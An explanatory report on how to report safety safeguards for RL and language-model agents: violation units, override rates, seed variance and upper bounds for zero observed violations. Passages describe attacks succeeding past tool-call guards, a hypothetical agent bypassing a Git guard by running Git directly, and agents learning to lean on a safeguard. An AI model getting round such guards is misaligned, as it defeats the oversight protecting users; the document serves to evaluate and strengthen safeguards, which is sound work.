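# Reporting safety interventions: violations, overridden actions and variance across random seeds

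## How safeguards act on an agent, and what a random seed changes

A safeguard is a mechanism that checks each action an AI agent proposes, before the action takes effect, and can block it, replace it or restrict the agent's choice. Engineers put safeguards on drones, industrial robots and, more recently, language-model agents that send email and move money. The usual way to judge a safeguard is to count violations (breaches of a stated safety constraint that occur) with and without it. This count doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job. If a safeguard blocked every action of an assistant that handles email and payments, the assistant would leak no private data and exceed no spending cap, so there would be zero violations, but it also couldn't send any email.

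A respectable tuning method can unintentionally produce a guard that blocks everything. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) took 23 language models that judge whether requests are acceptable and set each one's threshold to miss at most 5% of violations. For all 23, the procedure settled on blocking every request, which meets the 5% limit but makes the safety certificate worthless. The procedure had only 35 violating examples and used half of them at a time, which is too few to certify any less strict threshold at 5%.

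### The agent loop and three ways to intervene

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions, usually a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone. The drone's state is a cell on a grid, its actions are moves north, east, south and west, and the wind sometimes pushes it into the wrong cell. In one demonstration, it receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

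An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to its end. The return is the total reward the agent collects in that episode, and many papers discount later rewards. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze as an example. The only reward is a 1 at the goal, multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay, so an agent that reliably gets there in 15 to 17 steps has a return of roughly 0.85. The return does not reflect safety unless the designer includes a penalty for violations in the reward.

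A safeguard acts on the agent's chosen action before it reaches the environment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 earlier works by what the safeguard does to the action. Here, $\varphi(s,a)=1$ means that a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$.

- Replacement: if $\varphi(s,a)=0$, the safeguard executes some other verified action $\psi(s)$, which need not resemble the original. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does this. The learner presses the accelerator and the car stops.
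- Projection: the safeguard executes the verified action closest to the proposed one, that is, the $\hat{a}$ that minimises $\text{dist}(a,\hat{a})$ subject to $\varphi(s,\hat{a})=1$. A speed limiter on a van works this way: the driver asks for 120 km/h and gets 100.
- Masking: the agent chooses only from the set of actions with $\varphi(s,a)=1$, as when a cash machine offers only the amounts that the account can cover.

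*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to drive down an aisle at 1.2 m/s. With a reaction delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, it needs 0.95 m to stop, but an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of reliably clear floor. Replacement might mean a full stop. Projection would slow the robot to about 1.04 m/s, the highest speed at which the same formula gives 0.8 m. Masking would have removed any faster speed from the robot's options before it chose. All three prevent the collision, but a full stop also halts the delivery of pallets. A masked agent never proposes an unsafe action, so there is no override to count in the ordinary sense.

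Computer scientists call these safeguards shields, while control engineers call them run time assurance. Post-shields correct an action after the agent chooses it, and pre-shields mask unsafe actions beforehand. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares two types of run time assurance. "Simplex" designs switch to a backup controller (replacement), and "active set-invariance filters" make the smallest change that keeps the system safe (projection).

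Guards on language-model agents can be described in the same terms. These agents act through tool calls, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines as structured requests to run a named function with specific parameters, for example to transfer funds, query a database or execute code. The tool call is the action, and the state is the original request plus everything that has happened since. In Ray's formal model, the guard can allow a call, block it or substitute another action before the call goes out. Ray explicitly places this guard in the line of work on shields.

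A language-model agent's guard differs from a drone's shield in two ways that matter for reporting. The drone's shield tests a condition that a program can decide exactly, such as whether a cell contains a building. Deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, so the guard sometimes blocks acceptable emails and sometimes allows ones it should block. The second difference is what happens after a block. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a blocked call ends the whole attempt, and the guard also blocks whenever its checker crashes or times out. In other designs the agent continues, and the block can change what it tries next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a strict guard. 34 attacks succeeded only without it, and 5 succeeded only with it. Some of those five could be chance if the agent's outputs vary between reruns, but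 Ray is still right that logs of an unguarded agent are not enough to calculate how the guarded one will behave.

### Training or deployment, proof or test

A safeguard can be active while the agent learns, after it has learned, or both. In deployment, it corrects the actions of a finished policy without changing the policy; one method in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues is used only this way. In training, it also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the drone proposes to fly at a building and the shield sends it around. If the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the original proposal, nothing teaches the drone to stop making it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, subtracting a penalty each time the safeguard stepped in gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions,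 for both replacement and projection. Without a correction like these, the agent may come to depend on the safeguard, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with run time assurance always carries this risk. Zero violations during training with the safeguard on therefore mostly reflect the safeguard, not what the agent has learned.

Papers also too easily put two kinds of safety claim side by side. One is a proof. A provably safe method works out every state that an action could lead to, within stated limits on disturbances, and accepts the action only if all of those states are safe and each leaves a safe way to continue. It rejects some safe actions but accepts no unsafe ones, provided the model covers everything relevant about the real system. Könighofer and colleagues describe such guarantees as "always relative to the world model". In their demonstration, the model assumes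 that a second drone is actively trying to collide with the first, so nothing the second drone does can defeat the shield, but a vision system that misclassifies an object still can, because the model doesn't cover the vision system.

Probabilistic proofs have another limitation, because a shield can do what its definition promises at each decision and still let the episode as a whole break the specification. In the same article's toy problem, the specification allows at most a 10% chance of disaster within four steps, and one available action carries a 10% risk each time the agent takes it. A common type of shield permits that action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by behaving perfectly from then on. This is true at every step, so the agent may take the risk four times, which raises the chance of disaster to about 34%.

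The other sort of claim is an observed reduction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contains both sorts in one experiment. Without guardrails, between 20% and 78% of task executions, depending on the model and the task set, broke rules that a symbolic guardrail (a check written as program code) can enforce. The guardrails made breaking those rules impossible by construction. The 20% to 78% range was measured and would change with other models and tasks, whereas the zero follows from the code and should not change, though it covers only rules that can be written as code. A zero that was only observed in testing is much weaker evidence and needs to be reported with an upper limit on the true violation rate.

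### What a random seed fixes

A random seed is a number that fixes the many random choices made in training. These include the initial weights of the neural network, the actions the agent tries while exploring, the starting state of each episode and chance events such as the wind. Patterson and colleagues divide them into nature, which is how the agent starts out, and nurture, which is the experience it then has. The effects of the two compound because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to reach the goal early learns from different episodes than one that does not, and the gap between them can widen.

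A training run is one complete training from one seed, and it yields one agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) gives the classic demonstration of how much such agents can differ. It reports ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), although only their seeds were different.

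This is why the number of test episodes is a poor guide to how much evidence a paper has. Hamilton and colleagues trained each configuration on 10 seeds and then tested each final policy 100 times. The resulting 1,000 episodes are not independent, because each block of 100 shares one set of learned weights. Suppose nine of the ten agents never violate the constraint and the tenth has learned a policy that violates it in 80 of its 100 episodes. The pooled rate is 8%, which describes none of the ten agents. It also depends on one training run, and ten new seeds might produce no such agent, or three. Testing the same ten agents on 10,000 episodes each would measure the tenth agent's violation rate very precisely but still leave the frequency of such agents almost unknown.

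Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat and an algorithm to the subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a hundred times helps researchers learn about that rat, but they need to test more rats to learn about the subspecies. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, apply this principle by averaging the last 100 evaluation episodes of each run into one figure and using the number of seeds as the sample size.

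The confusion takes another form with language-model agents, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Running a fixed model on the same task several times (repeated sampling) gives different outcomes from the same weights, whereas repeated training changes the weights themselves. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the permissions a user gave them, uses repeated sampling. Agents completed 75.7% of tasks safely in a single execution, against 74.6% on the same tasks in the main benchmark. The average hardly changed on a rerun, which is reassuring about those models but is no evidence of what training any of them again would produce.

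Results can vary widely between seeds when researchers repeat the training. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports training a language model by reinforcement learning with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each. For one objective, the behavioural effect under study was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a team that stopped after one run would have had a publishable effect whose direction depended on the seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from the same kind of training, puts the standard deviation between seeds at about 0.05, or five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two single runs is well within the variation between seeds.

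The kind of repetition a paper needs depends on its claim. Repeated sampling over many tasks is the right evidence that a guard makes one finished model safer, but showing that training with a safeguard produces safer agents requires repeating the training. Papers use "seed" for both, so readers may need to check whether the weights changed from one seed to the next.

### What a full report answers

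Ray's test of the strict guard is a convenient case for applying the questions. It used a single 7-billion-parameter agent, with 949 episodes per condition.

- What went wrong? Four attacks succeeded with the guard in place.
- How often did the safeguard act? It blocked 78% of calls, which puts the first answer in a rather different light.
- What does the agent do without it? It fell for 45 attacks, or 4.7% of episodes. For an agent that trained with a safeguard, this question means switching the safeguard off and testing again.
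- What did it cost? Task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Opinions differ on how much this sort of cost matters. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats refusals of valid actions as a price worth paying, because a user can recover from them and often cannot recover from silent damage. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points to a limit of that reasoning: users who meet one false denial after another may disable the guard and lose the protection altogether.
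- How much does the result vary between runs? Ray gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.1% for the guarded attack rate. It reflects variation between episodes of one agent, which suits a claim about this guard on this agent. Variation between training runs is outside the experiment.

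## Counting violations, including when none are observed

When researchers report that four attacks succeeded in 949 episodes, they count each episode in which the attacker got what they wanted as one violation. Choosing a unit is harder with a robot. Suppose a delivery robot enters a forbidden area, stays for three seconds and drives out. If it makes ten decisions a second, it has taken 30 unsafe steps but made one incursion in one unsafe episode. Steps, incursions and episodes are all legitimate units, but switching between them can reverse the ranking of two agents, so readers need to know which unit the researcher counted and what they divided the count by.

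### Steps, episodes and accumulated cost

The usual reference point is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without entering hazardous areas or touching certain objects. At each step the environment issues a cost, separate from the reward, of 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 if it didn't. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) adds up these costs over an episode of 1,000 steps and requires the average total to be no more than 25. An agent can therefore "satisfy the constraint" while doing something unsafe in every episode, so the phrase should not be read as "no violations".

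Counting unsafe episodes can make an agent look either worse or better than its average cost does. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as violating if it incurs any constraint penalty. An agent that touches a hazard for one step in every episode therefore has a violation rate of 100%, although its average cost of 1 is far inside Safety Gym's limit. Another agent that avoids hazards in 90% of episodes but spends 300 steps in one in each of the rest has a violation rate of only 10%, but its average cost of 30 exceeds the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a safety probability alongside average reward and cost, which is sensible because safety probability and average cost can't be calculated from each other.

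The choice between counting unsafe episodes and unsafe steps should depend on the kind of harm. If a single breach is a disaster, as when a robot arm strikes a person, the share of unsafe episodes is the natural measure. If harm builds up with exposure, as when a motor runs too hot, the number of unsafe steps is more relevant. Step counts also depend on how often the agent acts. A three-second breach would count as 150 unsafe steps for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, so papers that count steps should state how long a step lasts.

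The expected maximum consecutive cost steps, a measure proposed in 2024, is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes, which neither count captures. Suppose two agents each take 20 unsafe steps per episode. One enters a hazard 20 separate times and leaves after a single step each time, so it scores 1. The other enters once and stays for all 20 steps, so it scores 20. Total cost, cost per step and the share of unsafe episodes are identical for the two agents, so these measures don't show that the second agent fails to leave the hazard promptly.

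This measures only duration, which is one part of severity. If each contact could break a vase, the agent with 20 separate contacts is the worse one. The score also ignores everything except the longest stretch, so ten incursions of 20 steps score the same as one. It should accompany the total count, not replace it. It also doesn't help much with language-model agents, where a single email might expose one address or 10,000. For those agents, the designer needs a cost that grows with the damage, or at least separate counts for trivial and serious breaches.

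The denominator can mislead even when everyone agrees on the unit. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks what language-model agents may do to files, code repositories and remote services, and compares it with simpler guards on the same 33 scripted tasks. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 effects that took place were unauthorized, or 69%. With a wrapper that asks for confirmation, the figure was 20 of 64, or 31%. The rate fell by more than half because the number of authorized effects rose from 9 to 44, while the number of unauthorized effects stayed the same. Each wrapper passed the safety test on 13 of the 33 tasks.

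### When the first violation ends the episode

Many environments stop the episode when the agent crashes. This is realistic for a drone, but it changes how long each agent is exposed to danger, and the worse an agent behaves, the less of its behaviour is observed. For example, suppose two agents are each tested on ten episodes of up to 100 steps. Agent A enters a hazard at step 20 in five episodes and stays there for one step. Agent B enters a hazard at step 50 in two episodes and stays there for 30 steps.

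| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unsafe steps, episodes run to the end | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Unsafe steps, episodes end at first violation | 5 of 600 (0.8%) | 2 of 900 (0.2%) |

A looks twelve times safer than B per step when episodes run to the end, but B looks almost four times safer than A when episodes end at the first violation, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed. Ending episodes early removes 58 of B's 60 unsafe steps from the count. It also removes 400 of A's steps, all of them safe, so A's rate goes up.

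The same thing happens when a guard ends the episode after its first block, as the one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* does. Some of the reduction in violations then comes from the guard catching unsafe actions, and some from the agent having fewer chances to act. To separate the two, a researcher needs to report the number of steps or tool calls taken in each condition and the rule that ends an episode. Counts of unsafe steps can't be compared between agents tested under different ending rules, and they can't be converted afterwards because the remaining steps were never run.

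Researchers usually fix the total number of training steps, so an agent whose episodes end early starts more of them. It repeatedly meets the hazards near the starting point and may rarely reach those further on. Total violations over a million steps then reflect a different mix of hazards for each agent. The unsafe-episode rate is easier to compare, provided the agents start from the same states and have the same maximum episode length.

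### Totals over training and the final agent

A safeguard used during training can prevent harm while the agent learns, make the final agent safer, or both. The final agent's violations are evidence only of whether it became safer. If a robot learns in a real warehouse, hitting people during training matters as much as hitting them afterward.

Safety Gym therefore has three metrics. The first two are the average return and the average cost per episode, which researchers track throughout training and usually report for the final agent. The third is the cost rate, the sum of all costs since training began divided by the total number of steps. Ray and colleagues insist that it cover all the agent's experience, including exploration, not just separate test episodes. With a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode stayed within the constraint.

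Their own results show how much better a method can look when it is judged only at the end of training. They compare PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for cost and adjusts its size during training. (Nothing checks PPO-Lagrangian's actions before they take effect, so it is not a safeguard, but the same measures apply to it.) Averaged over 18 environments, the final PPO-Lagrangian agents exceeded the cost limit by 2.6% as much as the final PPO agents did, while their cost rate over training was 24.5% of PPO's. A paper could accurately report a reduction of 97% or of 75% from the same runs. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes only cost above the limit, while the second includes all cost. The rest arises because the second figure also covers the period before the agents had learned to be safe.

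Ray and colleagues rightly call their choice of a rate over a total "potentially controversial". They argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events, so it corresponds directly to safety outcomes. They add that a rate, unlike a total, allows comparison between training runs of different lengths. But if a run has 20,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 2% at one million steps to 0.2% at ten million, even though the early harm is unchanged. They acknowledge this, and also that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Reporting the total and the number of steps alongside the rate addresses the first problem, and a plot over time mostly addresses the second.

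Safety Gym's successors split up these measures in different ways. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses Safety-Gymnasium, the most direct successor, to test safeguards during training, and finds that even approximate safeguards can greatly reduce violations there. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tabulate final return and final cost, and chart how often each algorithm was far above or far below the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time at both extremes than a rival method did, and a cost rate averages out such swings.

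*CRAX* (2026) plots cumulative constraint violation during training, averaged over 10 seeds, where zero means that a method never exceeded its cost budget. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, every method satisfied the limit at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier, which a table of final results would not have shown. *CSPO* (2026) measures the share of training epochs (blocks of training) whose average cost is over the limit, and how long the agent takes to get back under it. The recovery time is useful, but the share excludes the first 30% of the training budget, when the agent knows least and a safeguard is most needed.

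Researchers disagree about whether to count cost below the limit. The *CRAX* measure excludes it, so an agent that stays at 24 when the limit is 25 gets a perfect score of zero. Ray and colleagues argue for counting it, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk wherever the limit is set. For most safeguards, such as a rule that a robot must never hit anyone, the limit is zero and both measures count the same events.

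Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a good example of how to plot total violations during training. Their shield starts with the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It estimates these from the agent's experience and updates every 1,000 episodes. For each of five environments, they plot cumulative violations over training, with the mean of 100 repetitions as a line, the standard deviation as a ribbon around it, and vertical lines where the shield changes.

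Two comparison curves help readers interpret the plot. One shows an unshielded agent that is penalized in its reward for each violation, so it has an incentive to be careful but no safeguard. The other shows an agent with an "oracle" shield, which uses the true probabilities. The oracle curve is above zero because shields of this kind tolerate some risk. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether the adaptive shield's violations came from poor probability estimates or from a dangerous environment. In most of the environments, the adaptive shield had about as many violations as the oracle, which suggests that better estimates would prevent few of those that remain.

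One reason training and final counts differ in the same experiment is that the agent explores during training. On 5% of training steps, it chooses at random from all possible actions, including those the shield would block. These steps add to the training total, but the final agent no longer takes them. Brorholt and colleagues allow them because a cautious shield can otherwise stop the agent from ever discovering that a route is safe. The gap between the final shielded and unshielded agents is widest in an environment where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well. There, the unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes and the agent with the oracle shield in 4.5%.

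### Relative and absolute reductions

Ji and colleagues write that on their speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% compared with PPO, for a 45% loss of reward. The absolute levels are more informative than the percentage. Averaged over the six tasks, cost per episode was roughly 740 with PPO, about 30 times the limit of 25, and roughly 13 with PPO-Lagrangian, about half the limit.

Within the same set of results, a large percentage can go with a failure and a modest one with a success:

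| Task | PPO, cost per episode | PPO-Lagrangian, cost per episode | Relative reduction | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, speed limit | 165 | 28 | 83% | No |
| Ant robot, reaching goals | 45 | 23.5 | 48% | Yes |

Averaging across tasks also hides violations. Ji and colleagues state that all of their constrained algorithms stay within the limit on the speed tasks. Each algorithm's average over the six tasks is within the limit, but the swimmer result above exceeds it, and another algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, reached 2.4 times the limit with the humanoid.

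A relative reduction reported alone is most misleading when violations are rare. A safeguard that cuts violations from 2 to 1 per 1,000 episodes halves the rate, as does one that cuts them from 400 to 200, but the first prevents one violation per 1,000 episodes and the second prevents 200. If each safeguard also stops the agent from finishing 20 tasks per 1,000, the second is probably worth using and the first may not be. The first reduction is also very fragile, since one extra violation in a test of 1,000 episodes would erase it.

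An absolute reduction depends heavily on how dangerous the test was, so a safeguard tested against constant attacks will prevent far more violations per 1,000 episodes than it would in ordinary use. The relative reduction may vary somewhat less between settings, but this isn't guaranteed. Reporting both raw counts with their denominators takes one line and lets readers calculate either figure.

### Checking violations independently of the safeguard

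A violation count can't show what a safeguard missed if the same safeguard decides what counts as a violation. For example, a guard might review 1,000 tool calls, 50 of them unsafe, and block 40 of the unsafe ones. If the researcher then uses the same classifier to look for violations among the executed calls, it will find none, because it has already classified them all as safe. Violations will appear to have fallen by 100% when they really fell by 80%. A different classifier is better, but it may miss the same violations if both are built on similar language models. It is best to check directly what the executed calls changed in the world.

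A shield with an explicit mathematical model can have the same problem. One of the environments of Brorholt and colleagues has two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk that comes later. The shield permits any action after which the agent can still stay safe for a set number of steps with at least 95% probability. With a 75-step horizon, the shield met this criterion but let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of the final agent's episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. A 100-step horizon reduced this to 0.0%.

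The failure is visible because Brorholt and colleagues don't assume that a shielded agent is safe. They count unsafe episodes separately from the reward and calculate the final agent's probability of an unsafe episode with PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities exactly from a mathematical model of the environment. PRISM also computes the shields, but from estimated probabilities and over a limited horizon. The check is independent because it measures something different, safety over the complete episode, and this matters more than using a different program.

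Guards on language-model agents can also miss violations because they log only what passes through them. In Zhang's example, the runtime mediates an agent's use of Git, a tool for managing versions of code, and can refuse to publish changes. But if the agent separately has permission to run programs, a program could call Git directly with the user's full authority. The guard's log would then contain one blocked request and no violations, even though the changes were on a public server. Inspecting the server would reveal them. Zhang does something similar in one part of the evaluation, comparing the contents of simulated mail, customer records and calendars before and after each run.

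Researchers also need a rule for outcomes that nobody can determine, for example when a connection drops after the agent has sent a payment. Counting these as safe biases the result in favor of the safeguard. In *Agent libOS*, an unknown outcome invalidates the whole row of results, which is strict but honest. It might be more practical to report the number of unknowns separately and give the violation rate twice, once counting them all as safe and once counting them all as violations.

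### What zero violations can support

When a safeguard works well, the violation count is often zero, so the percentage reduction is 100% however short the test was. Readers need to know the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with observing no violations.

Suppose each episode has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the episodes are independent. The probability that a single episode is clean is $1-p$, so the probability that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ grows, a clean result becomes less and less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which its probability has dropped to 5%:

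$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 clean episodes this gives 2.95%. The rule of three is a shortcut that comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p_{\text{upper}} \approx 3/n$.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
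| 3 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The shortcut is poor below about 30 trials but fine above that. With it, a team needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. Even that rate may not be reassuring, since an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a day would commit about ten violations a day.

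The bound means that if the true rate were above 2.95%, 100 clean episodes would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 2.95%, which would require an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. Papers should also state that the bound is one-sided, because the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 and comes to 3.6% for 100 clean episodes.

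A paper that reports 0 violations in 100 episodes has not shown its safeguard to be better than a rival with 1 in 100, because a single violation raises the one-sided bound only from 3.0% to 4.7%. The paper may not have shown an improvement over no safeguard either. If the unguarded agent violates the constraint in 2% of episodes, there is a 13% chance of seeing no violations in 100 episodes even if the safeguard has no effect. When violations are rare, showing an improvement requires many episodes both with and without the safeguard.

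What counts as a trial depends on the claim. Steps within an episode are not independent, because an agent in trouble at one step tends to be in trouble at the next, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each don't count as 100,000 independent trials. If the claim is about a training method, the trial is the training run, since episodes from one run share the same learned weights. If a team trains ten agents and each completes the same safety test without a violation, the bound is 25.9%, so up to about a quarter of new training runs could still yield an agent that fails that test. Testing the same ten agents for more episodes wouldn't lower the bound. With three seeds, the number used in the original Safety Gym experiments, it would be 63%.

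The rule of three applies even where a calculation replaces sampling. The 0.0% that Brorholt and colleagues report for the environment with two roads is an average over 100 trained agents. PRISM calculates each agent's risk exactly, so the rule isn't needed for the episodes, but it still applies to the agents. If even one of the 100 had learned to take the dangerous road, with its 40.1% risk, the average would have been 0.4%. Apparently none did, so the upper bound on the share of new training runs that would is about 3%.

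Teams commonly invalidate the upper bound by fixing the guard and retesting it on the same episodes. For example, a team finds two violations, fixes the rules that allowed them, and repeats the test until the count is zero. That zero shows that the fixes worked on known failures, but the guard has now been fitted to those episodes. A valid upper bound requires new episodes that had no influence on the guard.

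### Why the bound does not apply to hand-built tests

Zhang reports that the full *Agent libOS* runtime completed all 33 scripted tasks safely, with 0 unauthorized effects out of 119 and 0 wrongful denials out of 119. Zhang warns that the figures "do not estimate open-world agent risk" and doesn't put 119 into the formula to claim that the unauthorized rate is below 2.5%.

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the claim is about. These 33 tasks are not a random sample, because someone wrote them, and people write tests for the failures they have thought of. The tasks also follow fixed plans, so a rerun should give the same 119 results, and there is no underlying probability for a longer test to estimate. A developer could copy every task once, get 0 out of 238 and halve the bound to 1.25% without learning anything.

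The 119 is also the wrong number to use because the metric divides unauthorized effects by all effects known to have taken place, which leaves out attempts the runtime blocked. All 119 were legitimate actions that the runtime correctly allowed. The number of attempts it had to block is a better measure of how hard the test was. The simpler guards let through 20 unauthorized effects on the same tasks, so the number of dangerous attempts is probably closer to 20 than 119. Even if those 20 were a random sample of attacks, the bound would be 14%.

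Hand-built tests are still useful for finding out which defences prevent violations. Zhang switched off parts of the runtime one at a time. Without the separation between different processes' memory, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorized, and without the rule that limits what a copied process inherits, 1 of 120 was. The evidence that these two defences are needed is therefore three unauthorized effects in total. Without the approval check on individual operations, 0 of 118 effects were unauthorized. Either the other defences make up for that check's absence or none of the 33 tasks tests it. Tasks in which only the approval check could prevent a violation would show which explanation is right.

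A team that wants an upper bound for ordinary use could draw tasks at random from its users' requests, replay them in a copy of the system and apply the formula to the results. This bound would not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one request that gets past the guard will send it repeatedly, so the violation rate under attack can be close to 100% even if such requests almost never occur in normal traffic.

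## Measuring how often and how strongly the safeguard overrides the agent

A violation count includes only what got past the safeguard. An agent that rarely proposes unsafe actions and one that constantly proposes them but is corrected by the safeguard can both finish a test with zero violations. They differ in their override rate, the share of an agent's actions that the safeguard changed or blocked. Researchers calculate this rate in several ways, and the results are often not comparable.

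### The override rate and three companions

Suppose a test has $n$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, and the safeguard overrides the agent on $o_i$ of them. The override rate is total overrides divided by total steps:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i o_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

Three other figures cover what this rate leaves out:

- Overrides per episode, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i o_i$, is how often the safeguard steps in during one attempt at the task.
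- The share of episodes with any override is the number of episodes with $o_i > 0$, divided by $n$.
- The mean correction size is the average distance between the proposed action and the executed one, taken over overridden steps only.

For example, suppose the safeguard steps in 100 times over 100 episodes of equal length. If it steps in once in every episode, the agent has a small, regular fault. If all 100 overrides fall in one episode, the agent is usually fine but once got into a situation it couldn't handle. The override rate and the average number of overrides per episode are the same in both cases, but the share of episodes with any override is 100% in the first and 1% in the second.

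Some papers calculate a rate for each episode and then average the rates, which can give a very different answer. Suppose an agent has one episode of 100 steps with 50 overrides (50%) and another of 900 steps with 9 overrides (1%). The average of the two rates is 25.5%, but the safeguard overrode 59 of 1,000 steps, or 5.9%. In general, with $r_i = o_i/T_i$ and bars for averages over episodes,

$$R = \bar r + \frac{\text{Cov}(T, r)}{\bar T}.$$

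The two figures agree if all episodes have the same length, or if length and rate are uncorrelated. With safeguards they are often correlated, because an agent in trouble tends to crash early, and some safeguards stop the episode. Dividing totals is better for a claim about the share of actions the agent chose itself, and averaging rates is better for a claim about a typical episode. A paper should report which method it used.

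A report should also specify how large a change counts as an override. A filter that solves an optimization problem at every step may return an action that differs from the agent's proposed action only in the sixth decimal place. Without a stated tolerance, the override rate partly measures rounding error.

### Override rates in a spacecraft docking task

Hamilton and colleagues' ablation study is the best source of example figures, because it reports overrides and episode lengths for every setup. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, safeguard and training method, and ran each agent's 100 test episodes with the safeguard on and with it off.

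In one task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to get within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The safeguard enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The figures below are for agents trained with PPO on the two-dimensional version, using a simplex safeguard, which hands control to a backup controller. The safeguard was on during these tests, and each row averages 1,000 episodes. The override rate is the second column divided by the third, which gives the same result as dividing the totals.

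| How the agents trained | Overrides per episode | Steps per episode | Override rate | Docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 269.1 | 451.3 | 60% | 60% |
| No safeguard, penalty for speeding | 1.04 | 763.3 | 0.14% | 67% |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 242.0 | 348.7 | 69% | 85% |
| Safeguard and penalty for overrides | 1.08 | 710.4 | 0.15% | 88% |
| Safeguard, learning from corrected actions | 370.81 | 370.82 | over 99.99% | 0% |

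The agents in the third and fourth rows had similar task success rates, 85% and 88%, but the backup controller made more than two thirds of the decisions for the third-row agents and about one in 650 for the fourth-row agents. A paper that reported only task success would miss this difference. The third-row agents also docked in half the time. They seem to have learned to fly at the speed limit and let the safeguard hold them there. Agents can therefore get good results with a high override rate while the safeguard is on, but finding out how they perform without it requires a separate test.

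Hamilton and colleagues report overrides in a column headed "Interventions/Violations". The heading almost certainly means overrides in the rows where the safeguard was on and violations in the rows where it was off. Their tables for a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, have an "Interventions" column that is blank where the safeguard was off.

Because of the shared column, there is no violation count for the tests with the safeguard on. The returns suggest that violations occurred, although a reader would naturally assume there were none. An episode gains or loses 1 point for its outcome and earns a little over 1 point for closing the distance. It loses 0.001 for each override and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. The agents in the third row averaged −22.5. Without speeding, even an episode that failed and drifted out of bounds would lose only about 2.5 points, so most of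 the loss must come from the speeding penalty. That penalty corresponds to about 240 steps over the limit per episode, nearly the same as the number of overrides.

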